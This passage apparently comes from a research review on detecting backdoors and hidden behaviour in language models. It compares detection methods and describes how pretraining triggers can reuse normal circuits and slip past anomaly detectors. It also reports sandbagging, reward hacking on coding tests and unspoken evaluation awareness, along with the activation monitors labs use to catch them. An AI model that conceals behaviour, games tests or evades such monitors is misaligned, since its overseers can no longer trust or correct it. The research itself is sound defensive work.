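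Researchers also tried to identify the trigger from the weights. This method ranked the trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the control models. A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a word, so an auditor would still have to test whether the word activates a backdoor.

### What each method needs and what it tells the defender

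All of these methods need access to the model's internals except comparing outputs, which needs only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens.

| Method | Clean model needed | Known attacks needed | What it judges | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcodes of neuron correlations | Many, labelled | Many backdoored models | A model | Little | Training the labelled models |
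| Barcodes of prompt groups | No | Labelled attack prompts | A batch | Little | About 37 seconds per group of 4,096 |
| Activation matching | One, preferably related | No | Prompts, to audit a model | Suspicious subjects | One fine-tuning run per suspect |
| Shared features | The base | At least one backdoor | A prompt | Features that an investigator can change | Finding the features; cheap afterwards |
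| Functional attribution | No, but trusted examples | No | A prompt | Groups of related prompts | Many passes and gradients |
| Weight comparison | The base | No | A model | Words related to the behaviour | Low once the translation matrix exists |

The two barcode methods need more labelled data than most of the others and give an investigator less information. A topological detector trained only on normal data would compete most directly with functional attribution, because both would need only trusted examples. Testing such a detector on Keenan and colleagues' backdoored models, with the same trusted examples, would be a fair comparison and shouldn't be expensive.

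### When a trigger uses the model's normal circuits

Three of the methods in the table assume that a clean model exists. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, the public base model contains it too and cannot serve as the clean model. A defender could still compare the suspect model with a clean model from another family, but harmless differences would then be harder to rule out.

There may be a deeper problem with searching for abnormal activity in such models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers put harmless triggers into the pretraining text, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French or German.

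To find the attention heads involved, Lasnier and colleagues gave each model an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length as the real one. They replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger. If this made the first token of a French continuation more probable, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar experiment, with French and English passages without triggers, to identify the heads that normally carry information about the language.

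They compared the top ten heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would give an index below 0.01.

The trigger therefore seems to work largely through components that the model also uses for ordinary French or German, so their activity would not look abnormal. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of out-of-distribution activations can miss such triggers, and that monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour might work better.

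The finding is also a problem for functional attribution, which is based on the assumption that a backdoor depends on different weights from normal behaviour. If a triggered French answer relies on the usual language heads, trusted examples in French might explain it well enough to prevent an alarm. But leaving out the French examples could cause false alarms on genuine French requests. Keenan and colleagues' language models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results don't settle the matter.

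### The case for looking for anomalies anyway

Despite this evidence, a defender can still expect to detect the trigger, because activity that is normal in a French conversation is abnormal after a page of English with no request to change language. The detector therefore has to check whether the activity fits the input, as well as whether it has occurred before. TED already does something like this for images.

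The model also has to recognise the trigger before it can switch language. Lasnier and colleagues traced this step to between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, where the real trigger already had a different effect from the fake ones. Even where the overlap is greatest, four of the ten trigger heads are not on the list of language heads. The features *LLM Forensics* found for the same kind of trigger also support this reply.

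This reply seems right to me in principle, but it is hard to put into practice. When the trigger is unknown, the early response to three Latin words might look to a detector much like the response to any other rare phrase. Bilingual users also change language without warning, so the detector would need a broad sample of normal conversations. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse normal circuits in the same way.

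Barcodes of prompt groups are poorly suited to this kind of check because they don't record which activation came from which prompt. They therefore can't show that a French-like state followed an English passage. A topological detector would need to use the input as well as the activations, perhaps by comparing each prompt only with similar ones.

### Concealment that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, someone chose the hidden behaviour and knew when it should appear. A model could also learn to conceal behaviour without anyone intending it. It might learn to give deceptive answers because they earn higher rewards in training, or to perform badly whenever a prompt resembles a test of dangerous abilities. There would be no password, and the condition for the behaviour might be too vague to write down. The defender would have no confirmed examples, and possibly no earlier version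 of the model known to lack the behaviour.

Results on planted triggers may not carry over to other concealed behaviour. Activation matching, for instance, depends on the behaviour being rare. If a model behaved deceptively on many everyday prompts, the trusted model would learn to imitate the deception too, and the difference between the two models would disappear.

The method's weakest results came from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the two suspect models that its developers had not chosen for a planted behaviour. They tested these widely used Chinese models for censorship of politically sensitive topics. Prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal in Qwen2.5 and 0.85 in DeepSeek, whereas the triggers in the backdoored models scored at least 7. Censorship differs from deception, and the researchers say their comparison can't show whether anyone intended the censorship. But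 the lower scores suggest that custom-built backdoors are unusually easy to find.

They had better results with a model that cheats on coding tests, where prompts about automated grading ranked first among the 518 groups. But other researchers had used specially written documents to teach the model to cheat, and nearly all of its later training concerned graded tasks. The method may have detected that training rather than the cheating. Without using the password, it also flagged multiple-choice questions in a sandbagging model, at 12.7 standard deviations above normal, but that model's poor performance had also been planted.

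The topological experiments closest to this problem don't test it either. Fay and colleagues' locked models learned their wrong answers from examples written for the purpose, and Tsai and colleagues put warnings about high performance into the prompts. A better test would use a model that had begun to cheat or underperform during reinforcement learning. Researchers could compute barcodes at checkpoints before and after the change and compare them with those of a model that had the same amount of training but didn't develop the behaviour.

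### What laboratories monitor now

Developers have begun to look for unplanned concealment in their own models. Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

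One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's text may therefore now reveal less, which makes monitoring its activations more urgent. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

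*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It trains two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activation, but it doesn't directly require the description to be true.

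Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally represented a situation as a test without saying so in its answer, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. No one had planted a trigger for this behaviour, so it is closer than a planted backdoor to the concealment that evaluators worry about.

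Other monitors, such as Google's for Gemini, use simpler activation probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and describes probes that detect the cheating as it happens.

These probes and text descriptions are a practical standard for judging any topological monitor. A probe for reward hacking indicates which behaviour to investigate, and a text description can suggest a specific explanation to test, for example by removing the signs of an evaluation from a prompt. An unusual mean 0-bar death does not indicate which behaviour to investigate or suggest an explanation to test.
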